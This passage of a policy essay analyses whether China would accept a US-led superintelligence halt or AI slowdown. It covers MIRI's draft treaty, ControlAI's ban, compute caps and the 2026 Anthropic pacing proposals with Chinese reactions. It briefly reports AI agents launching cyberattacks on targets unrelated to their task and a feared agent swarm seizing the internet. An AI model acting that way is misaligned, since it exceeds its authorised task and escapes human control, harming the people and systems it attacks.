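Detecting a violation before that point is also less certain than the number of inspectors suggests. A surprise inspection of a suspected site needs consensus on the Council, so the United States and China could each veto an inspection of itself. A formal finding that one of them had cheated would also need that country's vote. Each would have to rely on whistleblowers, routine monitoring of declared sites and its own intelligence services. Article XII allows a member to respond to a superintelligence project with sanctions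 and, as a last resort, with cyberattacks or military force. The Council reviews the action only afterwards. This protects China only if the United States believes China would use these measures.

### Does the plan give up the American lead?

Scher and colleagues list among the agreement's drawbacks that it "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI", but they don't explain this. If they mean the lead the United States has now, the claim doesn't fit the articles of their draft agreement.

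The phrase makes more sense if it refers to what the lead might have led to. American companies and officials who value a lead of a few months do so mostly because it might let them reach superintelligence first, or because AI that does research might turn a small lead into a large one. A halt removes both prospects and gives China a veto over when they return.

Whether the draft favors the United States depends on what a government wants from AI. The draft treats the two countries nearly equally on superintelligence, because neither may have it. But it leaves the United States ahead in the economic and military use of AI roughly as it exists today, and makes that lead hard for China to reduce. Chinese leaders who doubt that superintelligence is coming would naturally judge the draft by that lead.

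### Why MIRI expects China to join

MIRI's main argument is that the danger is shared. Scher and colleagues say that even a 10% chance of human extinction should be enough to persuade governments to agree to a halt, but they concede that, as of mid-2025, neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough to do so. In the talk, Scher contrasted superintelligence with nuclear weapons, which give a country an advantage over its opponents. A misaligned superintelligence, meaning one whose goals conflict with human interests, would kill its builders along with everyone else, so building one would not give a country an advantage over its rival.

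The argument is sound for superintelligence if its premise is right, but it doesn't apply to the models and chips that the draft leaves in use, which give their owner an advantage without being lethal. In the earlier worked example, which uses invented values, the risk of catastrophe is 10% and a frozen second place is worth 40. China then refuses the halt only if it thinks it would win more than about 63% of the races that avoid catastrophe. If a widening gap in chips cuts the value of second place to 20, that threshold falls to about 38%. A Chinese government could therefore accept everything MIRI says about the danger and still reject these terms.

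MIRI's post *The Coalition*, published a week after the draft, compares the agreement to a military alliance between enemies. Its examples include the Western Allies and the Soviet Union against Germany, and the Chinese Communist Party and the Kuomintang, which interrupted their civil war to resist Japan. The post imagines that either the United States or China is fairly confident that superintelligence would kill everyone, and that the other has enough doubt to hesitate. In that situation, the two countries would need to put their old rivalries aside.

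The Chinese example shows that bitter rivals can cooperate, but the Nationalists and Communists went back to fighting for control of China once Japan had lost, and their strength at that point mattered a great deal. According to the post, members of such coalitions often plan for the aftermath while the common fight is still going on. China would have the same reason to care how many chips each side held when the halt ended.

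*The Coalition* comes closer than MIRI's other writings to answering the lock-in objection. It says that nonproliferation and arms limitation may do more to preserve the status quo, while the MIRI plan aims to buy time to solve the problems of superintelligence so that the halt can end. This difference in purpose is a fair one to draw, since the nuclear treaty lets a few countries keep a weapon it denies to others, while the MIRI draft would let nobody have superintelligence. But even a temporary freeze needs rules about who holds what while it lasts, and the post adds nothing about those rules.

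MIRI also does not take up the problem elsewhere. The paper answers objections about the length of the halt, the research ban, authoritarian abuse and several other matters, but not about a freeze that favours the leader. MIRI's *New Report*, which announced the draft, promised further posts on cheating, countries outside the agreement and the choice of thresholds, among other subjects. MIRI's summary in May 2026 acknowledged that states do not want to fall behind their rivals, and described the agreement as the way to solve that coordination problem. No post on the governance team's blog up to September 2026 is devoted to lock-in.

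In its 25 November 2025 post on countries that stay outside the agreement, MIRI considers a related fear, that a country could give up its lead and then be overtaken by one that never joined. To encourage countries to join, MIRI proposes giving members access to the coalition's computing power for safe uses and penalizing countries that refuse. Outsiders would lose access to AI chips and chipmaking machines, and members would ban imports of their AI services.

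These penalties might work on a small country, but they would be weakest against China, the one country whose refusal would make the agreement fail. China already faces American controls on both chips and chipmaking machines. It also makes its own AI chips, though not very good ones, and trains models within months of the frontier. The plan assumes that China is helping to enforce the penalties, and MIRI argues that no outsider could then build state-of-the-art AI hardware.

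Scher and colleagues say that American and Chinese strategic interests "must be accommodated". In the draft, this mostly means control over the agreement: the seat on the Council, the veto, inspectors at every approved training run, and full access to what the technical body learns. These terms should matter to Beijing because China would help write the rules after several years as the target of rules written by others, but the terms do not give it more chips or better models.

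MIRI also argues that the two countries could reach an agreement gradually. Scher and colleagues outline a sequence, which they call a hypothetical scenario and not a recommendation. It starts with a joint declaration, including a promise not to strike first with AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Next come secure lines of communication, yearly confidential reports on the most consequential AI systems, and advance notice of large training runs. The two governments don't negotiate limits and test ways to verify them until the third stage, and the limits take effect in the fourth.

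Going slowly would give each side time to learn whether the other keeps its word, but the race would continue through the first three stages. American companies could train bigger models and install more chips during that time, and all of these would count as existing when the limits took effect. If the gap in chips keeps widening, as Epoch AI expects, China would be agreeing in principle to freeze a US advantage without knowing how large it would be.

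## Banning superintelligence alone: what competition would remain

An agreement that prohibited only superintelligence might avoid much of this problem. Companies in both countries could keep training and selling models up to a limit that neither country had reached, and China could keep trying to catch up. China would be giving up the chance to build superintelligence first, which it might not have managed anyway.

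Leahy and Alfour, in *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, argue for a ban of this kind on behalf of ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligence. They distinguish superintelligence from its "precursors", the things critical to building it, such as chips and today's models. They think any country would be right to ban superintelligence even if no other did, because nobody could control it. But armies, scientists and businesses depend on the precursors, so a country that gave them up on its own would weaken itself.

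Leahy and Alfour oppose a ban on new data centres in the United States because China would carry on, and American companies could still work towards superintelligence in their existing data centres or move abroad. They prefer an international agreement that takes effect only once enough countries have joined. They are writing for Americans who fear losing to China, but the argument ought to appeal to Beijing too, since a country that is behind needs chips and models to catch up.

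The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025, which MIRI cites, calls only for a conditional prohibition on superintelligence and doesn't mention chips or training limits. Its preamble is favorable toward AI tools that could improve health and prosperity. The statement had more than 71,000 signatures by July 2026.

Two prominent Chinese scientists signed it, according to The Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures*. They are Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University, and Zhang Yaqin, a former president of Baidu who now runs an AI institute at Tsinghua. Neither speaks for the Chinese government. The two scientists have each described routes to artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can do almost any mental work a person can, so they presumably don't want development to stop at today's models.

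The statement is worded loosely enough that people can sign it without agreeing on what it would prohibit. Stuart Russell, a British computer scientist, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", but a proposal to require adequate safety measures, The Daily Beast's *Godfathers of AI Warn Superintelligence Could Trigger Human Extinction* reported.

### What would stay open

If only superintelligence were banned, the US and China could still compete in at least five areas, and China is already strong in several of them.

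- **Applications.** Chinese national programmes aim to put AI into health care, drug discovery, education and government services. One company at Shanghai's 2026 World AI Conference described free access to data covering about 300 million patients a year. Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, know of nothing comparable in the United States or the European Union.
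- **Robotics.** The Chinese company Unitree made more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and robotics is a key target of a new $138 billion state venture fund. Graylin and colleagues consider China's hardware advantage durable, but say that its robots' software is weak and that the chip shortage affects this part of the work most.
- **Manufacturing.** China can use AI in an industrial base that already makes electric vehicles, batteries and sensors on a huge scale. Chinese carmakers are trying out humanoid robots on their assembly lines.
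- **Cheaper models.** Chinese open-weight models have overtaken American ones in downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models.
- **Chip production.** Chinese companies supplied nearly 41% of China's AI chips in 2025, whereas Nvidia alone had at least 90% of that market before 2023. In September 2026 Alibaba, the Chinese internet company, announced what it calls the country's most powerful AI chip, as ABC News' *China's Alibaba unveils new powerful chip and ambitious AI model plans* (2026) reported.

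Most of these figures come from Chan (2026), *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives. Competition would remain open under a ban on superintelligence alone, but it would not be easy for China, because American export controls would stay in place. China could make chips, but Washington could still obstruct its efforts.

ControlAI's version would also limit some of the competition that the basic argument leaves open, because Leahy and Alfour want an agreement to "regulate and monitor" the precursors to superintelligence as well. Penalties might include export controls on countries that build data centres above a certain level, and sanctions on countries that automate "too much of their economy". Leahy and Alfour don't define "too much", and a limit on automation would restrict China in the area where it most hopes to gain.

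The United States and its allies would also control the most powerful penalties. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, Miotti (2026), who runs ControlAI, says a reason to think a ban is enforceable is that Western countries and like-minded democracies control the supply chain for advanced chips. That control might make a Chinese official worry about who would decide that China had automated too much.

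### Whether China needs to reach superintelligence first

In a 2025 Astral Codex Ten post, *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Scott Alexander argues that China is running a different race from America. He divides AI competition into compute, models and applications. He says China expects to need about ten years to catch up in chip production. Until then, it will accept models one or two years behind America's and try to win by putting them into factories, robots, drones and weapons sooner. Alexander infers that the Chinese, except for the head of DeepSeek, don't really believe in superintelligence, because they would otherwise be alarmed by such a lag. His account rests mostly on personal conversations.

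Chan, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, reaches a similar view from Chinese policy documents and industry data, and told Congress that AGI is not Chinese policymakers' goal. In the Brookings podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026), Chan called China "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled", meaning that it takes AI very seriously as a technology to spread through the economy, as it did the internet. R. David Edelman, a former White House adviser, argued on the same podcast that a country gets power from AI by spreading it through its economy. Some American companies have told Edelman privately that they are uneasy about Chinese open models but use them because they cost 5% as much as American ones.

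If this is right, Beijing would give up little under a ban on superintelligence, and China could gain ground while it lasted. But low prices don't guarantee a profit. Graylin and colleagues found that text-based AI earns little in China, so Chinese developers increasingly depend on foreign customers, whom Washington or Beijing could cut off. In July, Beijing was reportedly considering restricting exports of its most advanced models.

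China may also emphasise price and adoption partly because it can't afford to win the race for the largest models. Alibaba plans to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, while four American companies plan to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. If China had more chips, it might shift its emphasis towards building the largest models.

If the Chinese government doesn't expect superintelligence, it would lose little by agreeing to a ban, but it would also see little danger to prevent. It might sign a declaration and then refuse the inspections needed to enforce it. Graylin and colleagues think proposals based on humans losing control of AI are unlikely to win support from Chinese regulators, who care more about information security and controlling content. The *Qiushi* warning of November 2026 suggests this may be changing.

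### Chinese companies that do want superintelligence

Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that AGI was a certainty and that superintelligence was the ultimate goal. A year later the company described its progress in recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves itself. Its Qwen3.8-Max model went through 33 rounds of automated improvement in about a month. Along with other training techniques, these rounds helped raise its score on one index of AI ability from 40 to 45, according to the company announcement in LiveNews.co.nz's *Alibaba Unveils Roadmap on Full-Stack AI Strategy* (2026). Alibaba also plans models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters, and more than 20 gigawatts of data centre capacity by 2032.

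Several Chinese companies and research groups are working on AI self-improvement. The lead developer of Xiaomi's models told policymakers and investors in March that there was an "actionable path" to it (Chow, *China races against US for AI’s holy grail*, 2026). Researchers from leading Chinese universities and technology companies have published a five-stage plan called "The Last AI Built by Humans" (CNA, *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve*, 2026). Z.ai's co-founder Tang Jie calls self-improvement a critical path to AGI but has also warned of risks to human oversight (Li, *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI*, 2026).

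Official policy is less clear. In its Five-Year Plan of March 2026, China promises to "explore pathways" towards AGI, and lists this separately from developing general-purpose models. CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development* goes further, describing AGI as a goal the national government shares with Chinese companies. The Jamestown Foundation (2025) cites Wu's speech as a sign that the Party and state now see general intelligence as attainable and necessary, but a company executive's speech is weak evidence of what the Party thinks.

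Qian's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* calls Beijing "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", which seems the fairest summary. The plan's executive summary doesn't mention AGI, and many Chinese scientists think AGI will require robots that learn from the physical world, which would take longer than the software route that American companies favour. Qian also warns against judging Chinese ambitions by how often people mention AGI. MiniMax, which other Chinese companies see as purely commercial, announced in February that AI was writing 80% of its new code.

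None of this shows that Beijing would refuse to give up superintelligence, which is a stated goal for Alibaba but may be only an option for the government. The more serious problem is that Alibaba also uses self-improvement research to compete on cost. Li (2026), in *为了1000倍于人类的机器思考，阿里准备做这三件事*, reports that Qwen3.8-Max, working on its own, adapted another Alibaba model to a new Alibaba chip and nearly doubled the amount of work the chip could do with that model. Qwen3.8-Max also reduced the area of one component by 42% in a chip design experiment lasting more than 60 hours. A ban on self-improvement research would therefore substantially restrict the competition that a narrow ban is supposed to leave open.

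### Where to draw the line

Neither ControlAI's article nor the Statement includes a test that an inspector could apply to a model. An agreement would need one, and the choice of test determines how much a trailing state gives up, for example if a Chinese lab were six months behind the leading American one.

Suppose first that governments ban models above a certain capability, such as the ability to do all AI research without people, and that the American lab is 18 months from that limit. The American lab reaches the limit first and has to stop. The Chinese lab catches up six months later if it keeps up its pace, or 12 months later in Gan's model.

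A Chinese lab would also catch up if the limit were set at exactly what the American lab's best model can do today, because the American lab would have to stop immediately. A capability limit locks in the lead only if it is set below what the leader's models can already do and the leader can keep those models.

A capability limit is the most attractive kind of limit for a trailing state, but it is also the least safe. Developers can't be sure what a model can do until they have trained it, so the limit needs a safety margin. If a new model usually brings six months of progress, the limit should be at least six months of progress below the dangerous level, and lower still if AI is speeding up the research. A high limit would also leave two rival countries with systems that could nearly do AI research by themselves, and either country might then need to cheat only briefly to build superintelligence.

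Now suppose that governments cap the compute used in each training run at the size of the Chinese lab's largest run so far, and that with its present methods the lab would need twice as much to match the best American model. If the compute needed to match a given model falls threefold each year, the rate MIRI cites, the Chinese lab can match that model in under eight months without a larger run. The American lab will have trained better models in the meantime, but it can no longer use its larger supply of chips to train bigger ones, though it can still use them to run more experiments.

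The same trend makes the cap less safe over time. After five years, a run at the cap would achieve as much as a run 243 times larger does today. In an example from Leahy and Alfour, training GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, may have cost about $43,000 originally, and training an equivalent model now costs about $73. Miotti thinks that within a few years building superintelligence might take so few resources that nobody could monitor it. Governments could cut the cap to a third of its level every year to cancel out this progress, but then the Chinese lab would never match the American model, which the American lab could keep using.

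A ban on research as well as large training runs would slow the fall in costs and keep the cap effective for longer. It would also keep the Chinese lab at half its rival's effective compute for as long as the ban worked. MIRI's draft is a ban of this type. Scher and colleagues present it as preserving access to current, safe AI applications, but it would stop most competition in general-purpose models.

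It would also stop much of the work Chinese labs do to make up for having fewer chips. DeepSeek and Moonshot have both redesigned the part of their models that relates words to one another, so that it needs less computation and memory. Alibaba reports that a new model design cut its training costs by almost 90%. The MIRI draft would probably prohibit similar work, although it might allow methods that only make models cheaper to run.

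| Area of competition | Capability limit | Compute cap | Compute cap and research ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | Open up to the limit | Open through better methods | Mostly closed |
| Cheaper models | Open | Open | Mostly closed for training, partly open for running |
| Applications and manufacturing | Open | Open | Open with existing models |
| Robotics | Open | Open if training stays under the cap | Hardware open, general-purpose robot models restricted |
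| Chip production | Open | Open, probably with inspections | In MIRI's draft, open until the two governments cap it, with limits on chip research |

Governments could also start with a compute cap and ban research later, once the trailing state had caught up. In the example, this would mean accepting roughly eight more months of progress in training methods worldwide. The US would have to give up part of its lead, and both countries would have to believe that those eight months were safe, which they probably wouldn't if they thought superintelligence was only a year away.

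### Whether the leader's existing models would keep adding to its advantage

Even if nobody could train a stronger model, people would keep finding new uses for the ones they had. The economic effect depends on how good a country's models are and how quickly its businesses adopt them. Suppose full adoption of American models would raise US output by 10% over ten years, while full adoption of weaker Chinese models would raise Chinese output by 8% in only five.

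With steady adoption, China would have gained 8% in output after five years and the United States 5%. The two would be level after eight years, and from the tenth year the United States would be two percentage points ahead for as long as the models stayed the same. The United States' total extra output since the start would not catch up with China's until year 15. China's adoption strategy therefore works best during a short halt. In a halt lasting decades, which MIRI researchers consider possible, the United States would eventually gain more from its better models unless China could improve its own.

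Gains like these level off once everyone has adopted the technology. The American advantage would compound only if it led to further advantages, most likely through chips. American companies could spend their AI profits on more chips to run more copies of their models. They could also use those models to design better chips, as Alibaba is already trying to do. The United States starts with better models and several times as many chips, so this process would probably favour it.

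The military advantage may last without growing in the same way. Leahy and Alfour describe Anthropic's Claude Mythos as already superhuman at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. According to Miotti, the head of the US National Security Agency confirmed that Mythos had broken into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours. As people repair old software, a model that never improves should find fewer weaknesses in it. But programmers keep writing new software, and the country with the better model would usually find its flaws first.

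A ban on superintelligence might also push both countries to work harder on the military uses it allowed, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with weapons that the 1972 SALT I agreement left unrestricted. ControlAI's proposed penalties for putting general-purpose AI into military command systems would limit this. The United States would probably give up more than China under these penalties, because its models are stronger.

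## The 2026 calls to slow AI and China's response

In 2026 the head of an American AI company proposed slowing AI development with China's cooperation, and Chinese officials and experts responded publicly. Nobody offered China a treaty, but their responses are the closest thing so far to a real test of whether the country that is behind objects to a slowdown, and why.

### Anthropic's plan for a bigger lead

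Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had argued for a larger American lead a few months before it called for a slowdown. Its May essay, *2028* (2026), describes two possible futures. In one, Washington tightens its chip controls and stops Chinese companies from distilling American models, and by 2028 American models are 12 to 24 months ahead. In the other, Washington does neither, and China is only a few months behind. Anthropic thought it might be possible to "lock in" the larger lead. Recent tests suggest the current lead is four to eight months.

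Anthropic argued that a large lead would also be good for safety, because in a close race companies feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments hesitate to regulate. Chinese companies also seemed less careful, since only three of the 13 leading ones had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. Anthropic supported safety talks with Chinese experts, but thought the prospects were best "when the US maintains a large capabilities advantage", because this would give Washington leverage over Beijing.

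The invented numbers from the earlier worked example illustrate when this leverage would work. If tighter controls cut China's chance of overtaking the United States from 50% to 20%, the value of racing would fall from 55 to 28, assuming no risk of catastrophe. China would then accept a frozen second place worth 40, which it would have refused before. But second place is probably worth less to a country that is further behind. If the same controls also cut the value of second place from 40 to 25, China would still refuse.

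Anthropic's forecasts suggest that being second in AI would become a worse position. The company expects frontier AI to speed up research on chips, biotechnology and materials, so that a lead in models becomes a wider lead in military technology. It also dislikes the word "race" because it expects a continuing contest for advantage with no finish line. A Chinese official who believed this would expect a frozen American lead to keep hurting China for as long as the freeze lasted.

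### The June pause proposal

On 4 June Anthropic published *When AI Builds Itself*, a report warning that AI systems might be able to design and train their own successors within two years. Anthropic wanted the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier development. A pause would require well-funded developers in several countries to stop together, on the same terms and with verification, so both the United States and China would have to take part.

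Two weeks later, five researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai examined the proposal in *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026). The paper raises practical objections first. Companies can train models out of sight in private data centres, and outsiders can hardly detect a new algorithm. In May, eight American technology companies had agreed to put their AI on the Pentagon's classified networks, where inspection would be even harder. Models would also change several times while governments negotiated, and thousands of start-ups and laboratories would remain outside any deal. The last objection is weaker against a plan like MIRI's, which monitors chips, because a start-up can't train a frontier model without a large cluster of chips.

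The Fudan researchers also doubted Anthropic's motives. The company had filed confidentially to go public three days before it published the report, shortly after a funding round that valued it at $965 billion. Five days after the report, it released two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Its own offer to slow down was vague.

Their last argument was geopolitical. Governments treat AI as a source of national power, so the researchers thought no state would willingly restrict its own capabilities, and that states could use a pause led by companies to compete with each other. They thought Anthropic was badly placed to lead such a pause. According to press reports they cite, the company had sent six engineers to the US National Security Agency to help it use Mythos and design offensive cyber operations. Anthropic refuses to let customers use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully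 autonomous weapons, but the researchers noted that these limits mainly protect people in the United States.

The Fudan researchers did not argue that a pause would lock in the American lead over China. They quoted an American analyst, Holger Mueller, who wondered whether Anthropic wanted to freeze the competitive landscape to protect its position, but Mueller was asking about one company and its rivals. This is only one article, but it contrasts with the response in September, when Anthropic's chief executive attached chip controls to the proposal and Chinese critics complained mainly about containment.

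The Fudan article ends by describing a 12 June order in which the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to stop all foreigners, including its own foreign staff, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic withdrew both models from every customer. The researchers joked that the Trump administration had perhaps read the pause proposal closely. The order gave Chinese readers a recent example of Washington keeping the best American models from foreigners. Washington could do the same throughout a halt.

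### Amodei's September essay

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown under his own name. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for changing his mind. AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets unrelated to their task. Amodei feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm could use a network of hijacked computers to take over the internet.

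Amodei was asking for pacing and said explicitly that he did not mean a halt to training. He thought that an extra year or two for alignment research, before models reached critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the danger. His plan had three steps:

1. Frontier companies let independent evaluators work inside them with access like an employee's. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
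2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as verification allows.

Amodei brought China in at the third step, writing that global pacing would require its cooperation. But he warned that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger to the world. He asked Washington to keep withholding advanced chips and chipmaking machines from China, prevent smuggling, and cut off Chinese companies' access to the data centres they rent abroad. *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (People's Daily Online, 2026) quotes him as expecting these measures to "widen America's lead significantly" over the next three to five years.

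He combined the two mainly because he feared authoritarian control of AI as well as reckless development. He thought that if democracies stopped building AI, they might hand it to authoritarian governments. He also promised that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice the American lead.

Chip controls would help with that promise by delaying the point at which China catches up. Suppose American companies halve their speed while Chinese companies, six months behind, keep moving at the old American speed. China then catches up in a year. If chip controls cut China's speed by a quarter, catching up takes two years. With the same controls and an initial lead of 12 months, it takes four. The "year or two" that Amodei wanted for safety work is also about as long as the lead Anthropic had hoped to lock in.

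The controls therefore make sense if democracies intend to slow down before China has agreed to anything, but much less sense as part of an invitation to China, which would be asked to join a slowdown while the other side works to put it further behind. Amodei evidently saw the difficulty, telling CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China and other adversaries did not slow down too.

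### Who answered for China

The most authoritative reply came from Guo Jiakun, a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry. Asked by a reporter on 14 September about the American calls to slow down, Guo said that fear-mongering, confrontation and "vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. He added that all parties should promote open and inclusive development, according to *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026) from Xinhua, China's state news agency.

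When Bloomberg asked the ministry to elaborate, spokesperson Guo Jiakun gave a milder answer. In the Chinese Foreign Ministry's transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on September 15, 2026* (2026), he said that the incredible speed of AI development made it more important to regulate it well and to strengthen safeguards promptly "to prevent it from getting out of control". He mentioned a new version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which Chinese authorities had released the day before. According to Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026), he also said that no country or company could solve the problem alone, and that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI.

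In his two replies, Guo complained about how Americans had raised the subject of slowing AI development, and he wanted other countries to have a say in the rules. He did not accept or reject a slower pace in either reply.

News reports disagree about which ministry responded. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* on the technology site The Next Web, attributed a harsher reply to the commerce ministry, which supposedly called the essay further proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony". The Associated Press, in ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026), reported a reply only from the foreign ministry.

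The Associated Press was right. The commerce ministry made the remark about hegemony on 9 September, three days before Amodei published the essay. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) shows that the ministry was responding to a warning from several US agencies that Chinese companies were distilling American models on an industrial scale. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reported the same statement that evening in the state-run Global Times. Mistaking the remark for a reply to the essay turns a complaint about American accusations into an official rejection of slowing down.

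The harshest reply to the essay itself came from the Global Times. Its 13 September editorial called Amodei's plan a "Cold War playbook" presented as a safety argument, and said the plan's real purpose was to curb China's AI development (The Straits Times, *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI*, 2026). The newspaper is state-backed, but its editorials carry less weight than ministry statements and are usually blunter.

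Global Times reporters also interviewed several experts. Xiang Ligang, a commentator on telecoms and technology policy, called the proposal contradictory because Amodei admitted that pacing would need China's cooperation and then asked for restrictions meant to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, thought Amodei wanted to protect Anthropic from cheap Chinese open models. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen who once worked with Amodei, said that technology companies gain from making AI sound more dangerous than it is, because an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure" and rises in value if people believe that AI will decide the fate of nations.

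### Objections to slowing down and objections to the chip controls

Many of these complaints were about the measures against China. One way to tell these apart from objections to slowing down is to ask which complaints would still apply if Amodei had left those measures out.

| Objection | Who raised it | Would dropping the chip controls answer it? |
|---|---|---|
| The plan is meant to widen the American lead | Xiang, the Global Times editorial | Mostly |
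| The US can't restrict China and also ask for its help | Xiang | Yes |
| Companies exaggerate the danger for profit | Liu, the Fudan researchers | No |
| Nobody can verify a pause | The Fudan researchers | No |
| One country or company can't set the rules | Guo | No, but talks on equal terms might |
| A slowdown would stop China from closing the gap | Ma Jihua | No |
| American companies would not really slow down | Ma Jihua | No, but verification might |

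Ma, a telecoms analyst, came closest to describing the trailing-power problem. In another Global Times report, *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), he said that American companies were calling for a slowdown to keep competitors from narrowing the technological gap. He didn't expect any company to slow its own work. Better terms on chips would not resolve his complaint about the gap if China still had to stop while its models were behind.

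So the trailing-power objection does exist in China, but most of the September criticism had other causes. Xiang objected to a plan to widen the gap, which is worse for China than freezing it. Someone could agree with Xiang and still accept a halt in which neither side gained on the other.

Lizzi Lee, of the Asia Society Policy Institute, raised the same difficulty as Xiang in more neutral terms. She told the Associated Press that each country wants to keep the other from gaining a technological chokehold over it. She said the obvious question for Beijing is what cooperation on safety would look like while Washington restricts China's access to the chips that frontier AI needs.

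### Whether Americans ask for limits when their lead is slim

Ma also saw American calls to slow down as typical of a country that is ahead, finds it harder to stay there, and so wants everyone else to go more slowly. Li Yong, a researcher at the China Association of International Trade, made a similar point about companies. He thought warnings of runaway AI gave them a face-saving excuse for not gaining an overwhelming advantage from their enormous investments.

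Some of the history fits this explanation. The Fudan researchers pointed out that Amodei did not sign the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, when the American lead was larger. Amodei says the models of 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them, so the extra time would have been of little use. We can't tell from the timing alone which explanation is right, because models became more dangerous while China was catching up.

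The theory fits the US government poorly, because Washington was not asking for limits in September. The day after Amodei's essay, President Trump played down the calls for government to slow AI, saying the United States was leading China and that "whoever wins AI, wins". That week House Speaker Mike Johnson said a moratorium would make the country lose its competitive edge. Ma and Li count these refusals as protectionism too, but an explanation that covers both asking for a slowdown and refusing one is hard to disprove.

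The theory could affect negotiations even if it is wrong. If Chinese leaders believe that Americans propose limits only when they fear losing, they would take an American proposal as evidence that China is doing better than they thought. In the worked example, a state with a 30% chance of overtaking and no fear of catastrophe narrowly accepted the freeze, which was worth 40 to it, while racing was worth 37. If the offer persuades that state that its chance is 40%, the value of racing rises to 46 and the state refuses the freeze.

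An offer made while the United States was far ahead would avoid that signal, which is a point in favour of Anthropic's preference for negotiating from strength. But it would also require China to accept a worse position.

### Signs that China might accept some limits

Chinese officials did not dismiss the danger. The day after his remark about fear-mongering, Guo spoke of AI getting out of control. The Associated Press also noted a recent article in which the head of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, called for faster work on preventing and managing AI security risks. These phrases are ambiguous, since the Chinese word for "safety" also means "security" and can cover censorship or hacking as easily as a loss of human control. The *Qiushi* warning two months later was more specific about human survival.

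China was also willing to talk. In the same statement that accused the United States of seeking hegemony, the commerce ministry said Xi Jinping and Trump had agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI. The ministry offered constructive discussions based on equality and mutual benefit, but threatened countermeasures if Washington punished Chinese companies for distillation.

Later in September, during Xi's state visit to the United States, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The two governments did this while the chip controls were in force and less than a month after the quarrel over distillation, so controls don't rule out every kind of cooperation. But a hotline doesn't require either country to give up models or chips, and both can benefit from hearing quickly about an accident. Because a hotline hardly raises the problem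 of relative gains, China's willingness to have one is weak evidence of whether it would accept a freeze.

In September, Chinese officials asked for equal treatment and an end to American restrictions, but none proposed a halt of their own. This counts against the argument that the loser of a race has the most reason to want it stopped. The American lead had alarmed some people in China that spring. After Anthropic revealed its Mythos Preview model in April, one Chinese cybersecurity analyst wrote that China was still sharpening swords while the other side had mounted a Gatling gun. The officials may have expected China to catch up, or doubted that Washington would agree to stop.

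Events in November gave them more reason for doubt, because the United States tightened a restriction on China before it accepted a legal limit on its own pace. The restriction, a 19 November rule on chips rented abroad, was one of the measures Amodei had requested. The White House had also backed steps similar to his plan for outside evaluators, but at the end of the month he was still asking for laws to limit the speed of American development.

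### The offer that nobody made

Amodei kept the same terms after the Chinese response. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed American legislation with risk assessments, audits, evaluators inside companies, and limits on the speed of development. He repeated that the United States should pursue coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". He called a pause infeasible and undesirable, because he thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that developers can build it safely.

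Eli Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, disagreed the next day in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). He argued that the United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume development only if those talks failed and China seemed determined to race. Even then, he would proceed as slowly as possible without losing and look for ways to slow China down.

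Their disagreement depends largely on how much time safety research needs. If it needs a year or two, as Amodei suggested in September, the United States might be able to get that time by widening its lead, and chip controls would help. Lifland thinks it needs many years. No plausible American lead would last that long, so if that is right, China's agreement is necessary, and measures that make China less willing to agree do much more harm.

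Lifland's order of events would also give China better evidence than a promise, because Chinese leaders could watch American companies stop before deciding whether to stop their own. The risk for Washington is that China would use the time to catch up, which MIRI guesses could take about six months, and then refuse to stop.

China has not had to respond to anything like this. Amodei's company, Anthropic, was in dispute with the US government, which had labelled the company a national security risk to its supply chain in February. He could not bind his competitors, lift chip controls or promise that American inspectors would accept Chinese ones. He also asked only for pacing, a smaller step than a halt. Chinese officials therefore gave up no available deal when they dismissed his proposal.

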